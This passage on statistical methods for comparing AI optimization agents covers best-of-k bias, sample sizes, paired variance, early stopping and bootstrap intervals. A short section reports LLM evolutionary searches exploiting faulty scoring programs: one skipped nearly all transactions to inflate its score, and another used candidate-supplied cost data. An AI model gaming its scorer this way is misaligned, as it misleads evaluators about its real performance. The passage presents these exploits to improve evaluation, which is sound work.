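Re-timing doesn't remove the advantage of more attempts, because the best patch from a larger number of attempts really does tend to be faster. Suppose two identical agents produce log speedups with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of ten attempts is on average 0.31 above the mean, and the best of three is 0.17 above it. If one agent gets ten attempts and the other three, the first will appear about 15% better.

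Even when two agents get the same number of attempts, which one wins can depend on how many they get. Suppose agent A has an average log speedup of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while agent B averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With one attempt each, A leads by 0.1 on average. Extra attempts help B more because its results vary more, so the two are about even with four attempts each, and B leads by 0.05 with ten.

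Evaluators can calculate the results for many values of k from a single set of logged attempts. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest, x_1 to x_n. If k attempts are drawn at random, attempt i is the best of them when the other k − 1 all come from the i − 1 attempts below it. The expected best of k is therefore

(C(k − 1, k − 1) × x_k + C(k, k − 1) × x_(k+1) + … + C(n − 1, k − 1) × x_n) ÷ C(n, k)

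Statisticians call sorted values order statistics. If each score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula gives pass@k.

Suppose five attempts had log speedups of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The expected log speedup is 0.30 for one attempt, 0.50 for the best of two and 0.65 for the best of three. For the best of five, the formula returns the highest log speedup, 0.9.

When best-of-k is estimated from n attempts, the highest score has a weight of k ÷ n. With 40 attempts, it gets a quarter of the weight in an estimate of best-of-10 and all of it in an estimate of best-of-40. Evaluators should therefore run several times as many attempts as the k they want to report.

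The formula doesn't remove selection bias from noisy scores, but evaluators can do so by ranking the attempts by their original scores and putting the re-timed scores into the formula. If the attempt that scored 0.9 drops to 0.7 when re-timed and the others stay the same, the expected best of two falls from 0.50 to 0.42.

### Forty seeds and a faulty scoring program

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare the evolutionary search strategies OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. All three used the same language model and scoring programs. Each strategy made 40 independent attempts, called seeds, at each of five tasks, and each seed proposed 200 programs. Three tasks came from computer systems: placing language models on servers (PRISM), finding cheap routes for copying data between clouds (Cloudcast) and scheduling database transactions. The other two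 were geometry problems. Higher scores are better, and the table scales the Cloudcast and Heilbronn scores for readability.

| Task | Expected score with 1 seed | Best score with 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | AdaEvolve 26.29, EvoX 26.25, OpenEvolve 26.24 | AdaEvolve 26.79, EvoX 26.26, OpenEvolve 26.26 |
| Cloudcast | AdaEvolve 1.50, OpenEvolve 1.33, EvoX 1.19 | EvoX 1.82, AdaEvolve 1.59, OpenEvolve 1.52 |
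| Transaction scheduling | AdaEvolve 4,766, EvoX 4,255, OpenEvolve 4,229 | AdaEvolve 21,277, OpenEvolve 4,973, EvoX 4,386 |
| Circle packing | EvoX 2.614, AdaEvolve 2.614, OpenEvolve 2.547 | EvoX 2.636, AdaEvolve 2.636, OpenEvolve 2.623 |
| Heilbronn triangles | AdaEvolve 3.04, EvoX 2.96, OpenEvolve 2.93 | EvoX 3.52, AdaEvolve 3.50, OpenEvolve 3.39 |

The leader changed on Cloudcast and Heilbronn. On Cloudcast, EvoX ranked last with one seed and first with 40. Oved and colleagues conclude that a ranking based on one seed can put the wrong agent first.

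But the ranking with 40 seeds is also uncertain, because each strategy had just enough seeds for one best-of-40 score. If two identical agents had normally distributed log speedups with a standard deviation of 0.2, their best-of-40 results would typically differ by about 14%, and their averages over the same attempts by about 4.5%. EvoX's lead on Heilbronn is less than 1%. Oved and colleagues also estimate how often smaller budgets give the wrong order, but they treat the order at the full budget as correct, so their estimated error rate at the full budget is zero by construction.

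AdaEvolve's very high score on transaction scheduling came from an error in the scoring program, which checked that a schedule listed no transaction twice but not that it listed them all. There were three workloads of 100 transactions each. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. OpenEvolve's best program skipped about 45 of the 300, and only EvoX's scheduled them all. Among these three programs, the ones that scheduled fewer transactions scored higher.

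Two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds found this exploit. One seed picked at random from the 40 would have a 5% chance of including it, and ten would have a 44% chance. When only the best of many attempts is kept, that attempt is likely to use an exploit if one is available, so it needs to be inspected closely as well as timed again. The exploit also raises the average. If both seeds scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would move AdaEvolve from first to last in the one-seed comparison.

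In a follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) checked the winning programs more thoroughly and found a second exploit. The Cloudcast scoring program calculated costs from data that the candidate supplied, and EvoX's top program exploited this. After they removed the exploit, EvoX's lead over random sampling fell from 8% to 5%, the same as AdaEvolve's. They didn't recalculate the ranking with 40 seeds, but the clearest reversal in the first study may also have come from an exploit. Rankings can change with the number of attempts, as the example of agents A and B shows, but these data are weak evidence that they did so on any particular task.

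### Equal budgets in programs, tokens or money

A comparison of search systems has to give them equal budgets, and the result can depend on whether the budget is measured in programs evaluated or money spent. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves money by asking the model for several programs in one response. On one GPU kernel task, OpenEvolve had the higher best score when both systems evaluated 100 programs (2.33 against 2.26), but TurboEvolve was ahead when both spent the same amount on the model (2.26 against 2.21).

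Comparing methods by the number of programs they generate is misleading because a request to modify a program usually includes that program and several others, while a request for a new program may contain only the task description. In their follow-up, Oved and colleagues found that one proposal in an evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while one independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. At equal cost, sampling would have had almost six times as many attempts as the evolutionary search.

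Counting scored programs also misses work that an agent does between submissions. In the search that Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgenticEvolve*, the agent may run up to ten experiments of its own before submitting each program. They therefore compare methods by model cost as well as by the number of scored programs, with five runs per method and tests on unseen problems. Their system matched its competitors' final quality with far fewer scored programs, but whether it was also cheaper depended on the model and the budget.

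Dividing the budget the same way for every system can also be unfair. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 proposals each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22 each. A test that prescribed one long run would have put OpenEvolve at a disadvantage. Each system's developers should be able to choose how to divide its budget, as long as they do so before the test.

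### Does guided search beat random sampling?

An evolutionary search is worth its complexity only if it does better than asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, tested this on circle packing, where the goal is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. They changed only the rule for choosing which program the model modifies next. ShinkaEvolve's rule favors programs that score well and that the model hasn't modified often. It beat always modifying the best program, and it beat always modifying the original program, which they call random search.

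Gideoni and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about evolutionary search by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two simple baselines on nine mathematical problems. The first baseline samples complete programs independently from the model and keeps the best. The second prompts the model with a few programs chosen at random, regardless of score, from those that ran successfully in the previous round. All three methods had a budget of $20 per problem, the same minimal instructions and models from the same family.

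Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second baseline did so on six. All three methods tied on two problems. On the other seven, independent sampling won two and lost five, while the second baseline won four and lost three. Because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, the four-to-three split is too close to show which method is better, but it does show that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery had no large, consistent advantage over the second baseline.

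Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems, where each method produced 50 programs. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, however, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialized search system, on only two, while the second baseline did so on six. Seeing earlier programs may have helped the second baseline, even though it didn't favor the better ones.

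The two studies of ShinkaEvolve are consistent on circle packing. In Gideoni and colleagues' test, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 and independent sampling reached 2.632. The two studies also use different "random" baselines. Lange and colleagues' baseline keeps editing one starting program, while Gideoni and colleagues' writes new programs.

Instructions can matter as much as the search method. With hints from experts, ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing in all three runs, but with minimal instructions it did so in only one of three. The same hints made both baselines' results worse. Giving every system identical instructions is therefore fair only if the instructions weren't written for one of them.

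In their follow-up, Oved and colleagues removed the exploits they found and compared evolution with independent sampling using the same number of tokens. Evolution led by 23% to 28% on three of the 15 combinations of task and strategy, all on Heilbronn. On the other 12, it led by at most 5%, except for one where sampling was slightly ahead. They attribute much of evolution's apparent advantage to the unfairness of giving each method equal proposals instead of equal tokens, but this seems to have played a small part in their results. With the transaction-scheduling exploit removed, switching to equal tokens reduced the average lead only from 9% to 7%. Removing the exploit had a much larger effect, cutting AdaEvolve's lead on that task from a factor of 5 to 2% at equal tokens.

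The comparison also stopped about a fifth of the way through the logged evolutionary searches, because there were too few independent samples to match the rest. At that point evolution was still improving and independent sampling had nearly stopped improving, so a larger budget might have favored evolution more.

Pirazzini and Lange compared three methods on two least-squares tasks, each limited to 200 programs: one long evolutionary search, 2, 5 or 10 shorter searches that shared the 200, and independent sampling. On both tasks, the program from the long search was about 15% faster than the best independent sample. But on one task, two searches of 100 programs did worse than independent sampling, which suggests that luck played a part.

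In ten repeated searches on a similar task, the running times of the resulting programs had a standard deviation of about 8%, calculated from the published standard error. Two single searches would then typically differ by about 11% through luck alone, so a 15% advantage on one task is weak evidence, though the evidence is stronger because the same method did better on both tasks. Giving both methods the same number of programs also probably favored evolution, because its requests tend to be longer. The sampling baseline was sensitive to its instructions. When the model got a more basic starting program and less information, none of the 200 samples improved on that program.

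Guided search seems to help on other tasks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares evolutionary search with independent prompting on programs that control mobile networks, with ten runs per method and 64 proposals per run. The evolutionary searches kept improving, while independent prompting gained little after the first few programs.

Automatically tuning a program's numerical settings may also achieve part of what a long search does, at lower cost. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that tuning one program from the middle of a search in this way often matched or beat the search's final result on mathematical problems. An evolutionary search should therefore have to beat both independent sampling and this kind of tuning at equal cost. Its advantage seems to depend heavily on the task and is probably largest where a good program can be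 improved in many small steps.

### When the best result is the right measure

Sometimes only one good program is needed. A company that needs a fast kernel for a calculation it runs millions of times doesn't care if 39 attempts failed, provided it can recognize the one that worked. Pirazzini and Lange's searches took about three hours and cost around $10 each. They estimate that a search breaks even after 500 to 70,000 uses of the resulting program, depending on the task and the program it replaces. The right measure in such cases is the quality of the final program, after new timings and tests on unseen inputs, relative to the cost of all the attempts.

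Evaluators should treat the whole procedure, such as making 40 attempts and keeping the best, as one trial and repeat it. Yang and colleagues ran each system five times per task, but their main table gives only the best of the five runs. TurboEvolve came first there in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and model. Every system had the same number of runs, but each score still comes from a single run, so it may reflect luck. Their chart of averages shows TurboEvolve leading on all eight tasks with one of the two models. That is better evidence that a user who runs the system once will benefit.

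A single record shows that the agent can produce such a program, but it is little evidence of how often the agent will. If one attempt out of 40 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.06% to 13%. If nobody reports the number of attempts, readers can't estimate the rate.

Comparing two records is just as uncertain. Suppose agent A's best speedup on a task is 3.0 and agent B's is 2.7, a difference of 11%. If A had ten attempts and B had three, A's best speedup would be 15% higher on average even if the agents were identical, assuming a standard deviation of 0.2 in log speedup. The 11% difference is therefore not evidence that A is the better agent, although A's program is still the better one to use.

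## Deciding how many tasks, attempts and timings are needed

Running each agent once may give the wrong ranking, but running each fifty times may cost more than the answer is worth. Evaluators can calculate a sensible number of runs in advance from how much the results vary and how small a difference they need to detect.

### Benchmark runs on a fixed set of tasks

Suppose two agents each complete n runs of the same benchmark. Let s be the standard deviation of an agent's score from run to run, estimated from repeated attempts, and let d be the smallest difference worth detecting. Each agent's average score has a standard error of s ÷ √n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of s × √(2 ÷ n).

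The difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. To get 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed value has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting d equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2 ÷ n) and solving for n gives

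n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

or about 16 × s² ÷ d². Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to calculate how many runs each agent needed on their 500 bug-fixing tasks. The three columns use the lowest, median and highest spread from their experiments.

| Difference to detect | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
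|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median spread, detecting 2 points with 95% power instead of 80% would take 15 runs instead of 9.

A benchmark of 102 tasks with the same amount of luck per task has a spread of about 3.32 points. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 7 runs of each agent, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 44. Running two agents 44 times each takes almost 9,000 attempts.

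The choice of s matters a lot because the formula squares it. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, planning from the overall success rate instead of the variation within tasks would have led to about three times as many runs as needed.

The 1s in the table need care because the formula assumes s is already known. Evaluators can't estimate s from one run of each agent, so they would have to take it from earlier experiments, and a new agent may be more erratic than the agents in those experiments.

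Two runs of each agent give a very poor estimate of s. With only four scores, a t-test requires a difference of 4.30 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. For example, the table lists two runs for a 5-point difference with s = 1.5. The power is 92% if s is known but only about 45% if it is estimated from those four scores. A third run of each agent raises the 45% to 86%. When the formula gives a larger number, such as 9, one additional run of each agent is enough to make up for not knowing s.

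Kalibera and Jones recommend at least five repetitions at the highest level of a timing experiment, even for very steady programs, because fewer can hardly give a good estimate of the variance. Evaluators of agents can often use fewer complete runs if they estimate s from the variation within each task, as described earlier.

### These tasks or tasks like them

The formula also treats the tasks as fixed. Enough runs can show that agent A is better on these 102 tasks, but not that A would be better on another 102.

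In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distinction matters. They had 16 models write programs for 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, with five attempts per problem. For a typical model, a confidence interval calculated as if the model's 495 results were independent was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about these 99.

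An interval that treats every attempt as independent is too narrow for claims about new problems, because five attempts at one problem give less information about other problems than one attempt at each of five problems. It is too wide for claims about the same problems, because it counts differences in their difficulty as luck, although those differences are the same in every run. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

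Unlimited attempts would have narrowed a typical model's interval for new problems by only 14%, because the models solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never. That figure is for one model's score, and extra attempts can help much more when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because the comparison removes the difficulty they share.

Benchmarks can report the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs and from the choice of tasks. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific tasks with five attempts each, calculates the variance between runs on its own tasks. It also draws sets of 65 tasks at random from the originals, with replacement, to estimate how much the results depend on which tasks were chosen. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which has 26 engineering tasks, does something similar with three runs of one agent. Its interval is narrower when only the runs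 vary than when the tasks vary too.

### The variance of a paired difference

For speedups, the same calculation starts from the gap between two agents' log speedups on each task. Suppose each agent makes r attempts at each of N tasks, and evaluators time every patch in m separate sessions, with a new build in each session for compiled code. Three kinds of variation affect the average gap:

- ω is the agent-by-task spread, the standard deviation across tasks of the true gap between the two agents. If A is 40% faster than B on some tasks and 20% slower on others, ω is large.
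- σ is the attempt spread, the standard deviation between one agent's attempts at the same task. Failed patches add to it according to the scoring rule.
- e is the timing spread, the standard deviation between sessions for the same patch.

On one task, the average of A's r attempts has a variance of σ² ÷ r from the attempts. Timing adds e² ÷ m for each patch, or e² ÷ (r × m) for the average of r patches. The same applies to B, so the gap between them has twice this variance. The true gap also differs from task to task, with a variance of ω². Averaging over N independent tasks divides everything by N:

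variance of the average gap = (ω² + 2σ² ÷ r + 2e² ÷ (r × m)) ÷ N

When two agents are compared on the same task, the room for improvement that the task gives both of them cancels out. The original program's running time also cancels out, provided that both patches are compared with the same timings of it.

The smallest difference that the comparison can detect with 80% power is 2.8 times the square root of this variance. Suppose N = 100, ω = 0.30, σ = 0.40 and e = 0.03, with one timing session per patch. With one attempt per task, the variance is

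(0.09 + 0.32 + 0.0018) ÷ 100 = 0.0041

The standard error is 0.064 on the log scale, and 2.8 times that is 0.18. The comparison can therefore detect a difference if one agent's programs are about 20% faster than the other's.

| Attempts per task and agent | Detectable difference, tasks like these | Detectable difference, these 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 15% | 12% |
| 5 | 12% | 7% |
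| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 9% | 0% |

The last column leaves out ω² because its claim is about the agents' gaps on these particular tasks. In the middle column, ω keeps the smallest detectable gap from falling below 9%, however many attempts are made per task. Running 500 tasks once each would detect a gap of 8%, with the same total number of attempts as running 100 tasks five times each.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same kind of formula for questions answered by language models and rearranges it to find the number of questions. For speedups, leaving timing error in its place, this becomes

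N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 2σ² ÷ r + 2e² ÷ (r × m)) ÷ d²

For a 10% difference in the example, d is ln 1.1, or 0.095, and detecting it would take 356 tasks with one attempt each or 134 with five. In Miller's own example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even when answers to the same question don't vary between attempts. Few optimization benchmarks are that large, so evaluators often can't support claims about small differences in general skill.

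These numbers assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same software project often resemble each other. Bakshy and Frachtenberg (2015), in *Design and Analysis of Benchmarking Experiments for Distributed Internet Services*, describe this problem at Facebook, where repeated timings of one user's request were much more alike than timings of different users' requests. If groups of T results have a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance is larger than for independent results by a factor of

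1 + (T − 1) × ρ

For most of the busiest services tested, the correlation between timings of the same request (ρ) was between 0.8 and 0.97. When ρ is 0.9, ten timings of one request give only as much information as 1.1 independent requests.

The correlation between different tasks is probably much weaker, but it can still matter. Suppose a benchmark has 102 tasks in groups of about ten per project, and the gaps between agents have a correlation of 0.1 within a project. The factor is 1.9, so the benchmark gives about as much information as 54 independent tasks. It gives less if most of the tasks come from one or two projects, as they do in GSO.

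### When more timing helps

In the example, timing contributes 0.0018 of the 0.4118 total. Timing each patch in ten sessions instead of one would reduce the detectable difference only from 19.68% to 19.64%. Spending the money on new attempts or tasks would help far more.

This changes when the speedups are tiny. Suppose agents tune a database that experts have already optimized, so that most patches change its speed by a percent or two. Let ω and σ both be 0.01, with the same timing spread of 0.03. With 100 tasks, one attempt each and one timing session per patch, the variance is

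(0.0001 + 0.0002 + 0.0018) ÷ 100

and timing accounts for 86% of it. The comparison can detect a difference of 1.3%. With ten timing sessions per patch, it can detect 0.6%. Five attempts per task with one session each would achieve about the same, but attempts usually cost much more than timings.

Once e² ÷ m is less than about a tenth of σ², more timing will hardly improve the comparison. Evaluators may still want to time individual patches more often if they plan to report the speedup of each one.

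### Splitting a budget between tasks and attempts

New tasks reduce every part of the variance, but someone has to write and screen them. Let c_t be the cost of adding one task and c_a the cost of one attempt with its timings. A comparison of two agents then costs

N × (c_t + 2 × r × c_a)

Kalibera and Jones's formula for timing repetitions gives the cheapest split, with tasks in place of processes and pairs of attempts, one by each agent, in place of iterations. A new task costs c_t and contributes a variance of ω². A pair of attempts costs 2 × c_a and contributes 2σ², where σ can include the timing error. The 2s cancel, so the best number of attempts per agent is

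r = (σ ÷ ω) × √(c_t ÷ c_a)

Repeated attempts are worthwhile if tasks are expensive or if attempts vary more than the gaps between agents do.

Suppose a new task costs $200, an attempt costs $5, and the spreads are the same as before. The best number of attempts per task is (0.40 ÷ 0.30) × √40, or about 8. The table shows what a $20,000 budget can achieve for a claim about tasks like these.

| Attempts per task and agent | Tasks | Detectable difference |
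|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 20% |
| 2 | 90 | 16% |
| 5 | 80 | 13% |
| 8 | 71 | 13% |
| 20 | 50 | 14% |

Anything from 5 to 20 attempts works almost equally well. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of attempts made similarly little difference for single models. They argue that extra attempts on their benchmark added little precision, so the main reason to make a second or third was to learn how much the results vary.

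A task's cost per comparison also depends on how often evaluators reuse it. If they use the benchmark for 20 comparisons, each comparison's share of the $200 is only $10, and the best number of attempts per task falls to about 2. If plenty of suitable tasks already exist and cost nothing to add, one attempt at each is best.

The two agents don't need the same number of attempts if the score is an average over attempts. For the lowest variance at a given cost, the number for each agent should be proportional to its attempt spread divided by the square root of its cost per attempt. If A costs $1 per attempt and B costs $16, and their spreads are equal, A should get four times as many attempts as B. (This doesn't apply to best-of-k scores, where extra attempts would give A an advantage.)

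Sometimes the benchmark is fixed, but running all of it several times is too expensive. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for this case, where evaluators run a random selection of M tasks from a benchmark of N. The selection adds

(1 − M ÷ N) × ω² ÷ M

to the variance, which falls to zero when M reaches N. Suppose evaluators can afford 102 attempts per agent on a benchmark of 102 tasks. Two attempts at each of 51 tasks would give a standard error 13% larger than one attempt at each of the 102, with the spreads from the example. For a claim about the whole benchmark, it is therefore best to cover every task once before repeating any.

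Repeats can then go to the tasks where they are most useful, which may include those an agent solves half the time but not those it always fails. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats of selected ones. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the method gave narrower confidence intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, and uniform sampling would need about twice as many outputs to achieve that. Evaluators who divide attempts unevenly still need to give each task its proper weight in the score, or tasks with more attempts will count too much.

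### A pilot before the main experiment

The formulas need values for ω, σ and e, and a small pilot can supply them:

1. Choose 30 tasks at random. Have each agent attempt every task three times, and time each patch in two sessions.
2. For each patch, calculate the variance between its sessions. The average over all patches is e².
3. For each agent and task, calculate the variance between the three attempts and average it. Subtract e² ÷ 2, the part due to timing, to get σ².
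4. For each task, subtract B's average log speedup from A's. Calculate the variance of these gaps across tasks, then subtract 2σ² ÷ 3 and 2e² ÷ 6, the parts due to attempts and timing, to get ω².
5. Decide on the smallest difference that matters.
6. Calculate the number of tasks, attempts and timings, and write down the plan before starting the main experiment.

Suppose the gaps in step 4 have a variance of 0.20 and σ is 0.40. Attempts account for 0.107 of that variance and timing for almost none, so ω² is about 0.093 and ω is 0.30. With only 30 tasks, this estimate is rough, and the true ω could easily be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.38. The best split between tasks and attempts isn't very sensitive to such errors, but the total number of tasks needed is, so it is wise to plan with an ω above the estimate.

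*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a pilot in a similar way for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. About 80% of the variance came from differences between questions, so the plan after a pilot of 30 questions was to use the remaining 170 first and then vary the wording of the instructions. Repeating the same questions in the same words would have reduced the error much less.

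The smallest difference that matters should depend on the decision the comparison will inform. A senior researcher at an industrial laboratory told Kalibera and Jones that only differences of 10% would be interesting for new work, but 2–3% or even 1% would matter when checking whether a change had made a system slower. For agents, the threshold may depend on price. If agent A costs twice as much as agent B, a company can work out how much faster A's programs would have to run to recoup the extra cost.

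The difference observed in the pilot is a poor guide to how many runs the main experiment needs. It is very uncertain, and people are more likely to pursue a comparison when it happens to look large. An experiment planned around an inflated difference would be too small to detect the true one. If the planned number of runs is too expensive, evaluators can limit the claim to the tasks tested, accept that they will detect only larger differences, or not run the comparison.

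Kalibera and Jones calculate the final confidence interval only from the main experiment. If the pilot underestimated the variation, the interval will be wider than planned but still valid.

### Stopping early

If one agent turns out to be far better, evaluators may not need all the runs they planned. But checking the p-value after every batch and stopping when it falls below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another opportunity for one. With two identical agents and five equally spaced checks, the probability of at least one false positive is about 14%.

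A group sequential test corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses Stuart Pocock's version, which applies about the same threshold every time. With five checks, the difference must reach 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 to keep the total probability of a false alarm at 5%.

The stricter threshold may require more runs if the test never stops early. In an ordinary test, detecting a 3-point difference on 102 tasks takes 20 runs of each agent. With five checks, the maximum is about 23% higher, or 25 runs of each agent, so evaluators would check after every five runs. If the true difference is 6 points, the test has about a two-in-three chance of stopping at the first check, after five runs of each agent.

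Evaluators can also stop when the result is unlikely to be useful. Arviv and colleagues describe two rules for this. The futility rule ends the test when the data make a worthwhile difference improbable, and the equivalence rule ends it when the difference falls within a margin that users don't care about.

In tests on published results for models that answer questions about images, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples when two models were more than 2 points apart. But about 24% of the pairs didn't reach significance even with the full benchmark of 14,400 examples. With a 2-point equivalence margin, many of these close comparisons ended much earlier.

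Arviv and colleagues also report that their sequential method separated 76% of pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. But their method could use up to 14,400 examples when necessary, and they note that the fixed test was statistically more powerful for the same number of examples. Sequential testing saves examples by ending easy comparisons early, so it saves few when agents perform similarly.

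Three precautions matter for agents:

- **Random order.** If the claim is about the whole benchmark and each batch contains new tasks, the tasks must come in random order. Otherwise, an early result may reflect only the easy ones.
- **Complete batches.** Evaluators should wait until every attempt in a batch has finished, because the attempts that finish first may not be typical.
- **Cautious estimates.** A test is more likely to stop when luck has enlarged the difference, so the estimate at that point tends to be too high. This is another form of selection bias.

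A test that allows a few checks of the results along the way must fix the number of checks in advance. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation cheaper, describes "anytime-valid" methods that allow a check after every result. These methods usually need more data than a test with a few planned checks, but they suit evaluators who can't agree on when to check.

When runs are few and their scores are far from normally distributed, a permutation test is a better basis for early stopping. If two agents are identical, the labels on their scores are interchangeable. The test therefore reassigns the labels in every possible way and counts how often the difference between the agents is at least as large as the one observed. Five runs of each agent allow 252 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 252, or 0.8%. Three runs of each allow only 20, so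 the smallest is 10%, and the result can't be significant at the 5% level even if all of A's runs beat all of B's.

In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) combine this test with planned checks to compare agents that learn by trial and error, such as programs that learn to control simulated robots. They run each agent five times, test for a difference, and add five more runs of each if the result is unclear, up to a limit such as 30. Five runs were enough to separate the methods SAC and PPO on one task, but 30 were not enough on another. Mathieu and colleagues describe the second result as equal performance, but there may be a small difference that the test failed to find. The method compares agents on one task at a time and doesn't combine results across tasks.

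### A few long, expensive tasks

A single task in some agent benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, according to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026). Evaluators may therefore be able to afford only five tasks, which severely limits what they can claim about other tasks. With an agent-by-task spread of 0.30, even unlimited attempts at five tasks leave a standard error of 0.30 ÷ √5, or 0.13. Because five tasks also give a poor estimate of the spread, one agent's programs would have to be about 66% faster for the comparison to have 80% power. Even if A beats B on all five tasks, a test that only counts wins gives a p-value of 2 ÷ 32, or 0.06.

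A claim about only these five tasks is more realistic, though still expensive. If σ is 0.40, detecting a 20% difference would take 16 attempts per agent on each task. That is 160 attempts across two agents, or $32,000 at $200 each.

With only one task, the number of attempts needed depends heavily on what is being compared. For their flight-delay program, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated how many runs would be needed to detect the differences they had observed. Comparing a larger model with a smaller one would take about 21 runs of each. Comparing two agents on the same model would take about 39 with the larger model and 113 with the smaller one. These figures may be too low because they are based on the widest gap observed between agents on each model.

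Showing that the agents improved the starting program took far fewer runs. In the set of 312 runs, every run that followed the task's rules improved it, and the average gain on the smaller model was about 2.2 times the spread between runs. Evaluators with a small budget can therefore often show that an agent is useful on a particular task, even if they can't rank it against other agents.

But such a result may not hold for a slightly different task. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code, and the larger model's advantage shrank to less than half of the spread between runs. With more attempts on the first year's data, they could have measured the original gain more precisely, but they needed new data to find out how much of it would last.

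## Analysing, reporting and judging a comparison

After the runs, evaluators have a log speedup for every attempt by each agent at each task. They still have to combine these into one estimate of the difference between the agents and work out how uncertain that estimate is.

### From attempts to an interval

For two agents, A and B, the analysis goes in this order:

1. Average each agent's log speedups over its attempts at each task, giving failed patches the value fixed in advance.
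2. On each task, subtract B's average from A's.
3. Average these gaps over all tasks.
4. Calculate an interval for the average gap.

Here is a very small invented example.

| Task | A's attempts | B's attempts | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.6, 0.0 (failed) | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.0 |

The average gap is 0.1, so A's programs are about 11% faster.

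The interval comes from a two-level bootstrap like the one described earlier for timings, with tasks in place of processes and attempts in place of iterations. It might draw tasks 3, 1 and 3, then two of each agent's attempts for each task drawn. If the attempts drawn for the first task 3 are 1.6 and 1.6 for A, and 0.9 and 0.7 for B, the difference between their means is 0.8. The three differences are averaged to give one value, and repeating the process about 10,000 times gives the values that determine the interval.

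Drawing tasks imitates the luck of having picked these particular tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, found in simulations that bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often without this step. Drawing attempts matters less, because luck in the attempts already adds to the variation in gaps between tasks. Drawing attempts as well counts some of that luck twice. With the spreads from the previous section (0.30 between tasks and 0.40 between attempts) and five attempts per task, the two-level interval is about 15% too wide. Evaluators can accept the extra width as a safety margin, or draw only tasks and keep all the attempts at each one.

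If a claim covers only the tasks tested, researchers should calculate its bootstrap confidence interval by keeping every task and resampling only the attempts within each one. With three attempts per task, this interval is about 18% too narrow because the bootstrap underestimates variation in very small groups. Multiplying the interval's width by √(3 ÷ 2) corrects this.

The order of the draws in a bootstrap also affects the interval. *GraSP* (2026) describes a bootstrap that draws whole runs first and then tasks within each run, which accounts for problems that affect an entire run. But if the bootstrap draws tasks separately for each run, it treats a task that appears in all three runs as three different tasks, and the interval is too narrow to support a claim about new tasks.

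Evaluators don't need a bootstrap for a plain average. Miller points out that the standard error is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by √N, where N is the number of tasks. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated scores such as a harmonic mean. With few tasks, the formula combined with Student's t is also safer, because the bootstrap gives narrower intervals, typically by about 15% for 12 tasks.

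### How much pairing helps

Subtracting task by task removes the difficulty that both agents share. If SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two agents' own averages and ρ is the correlation between their results across tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

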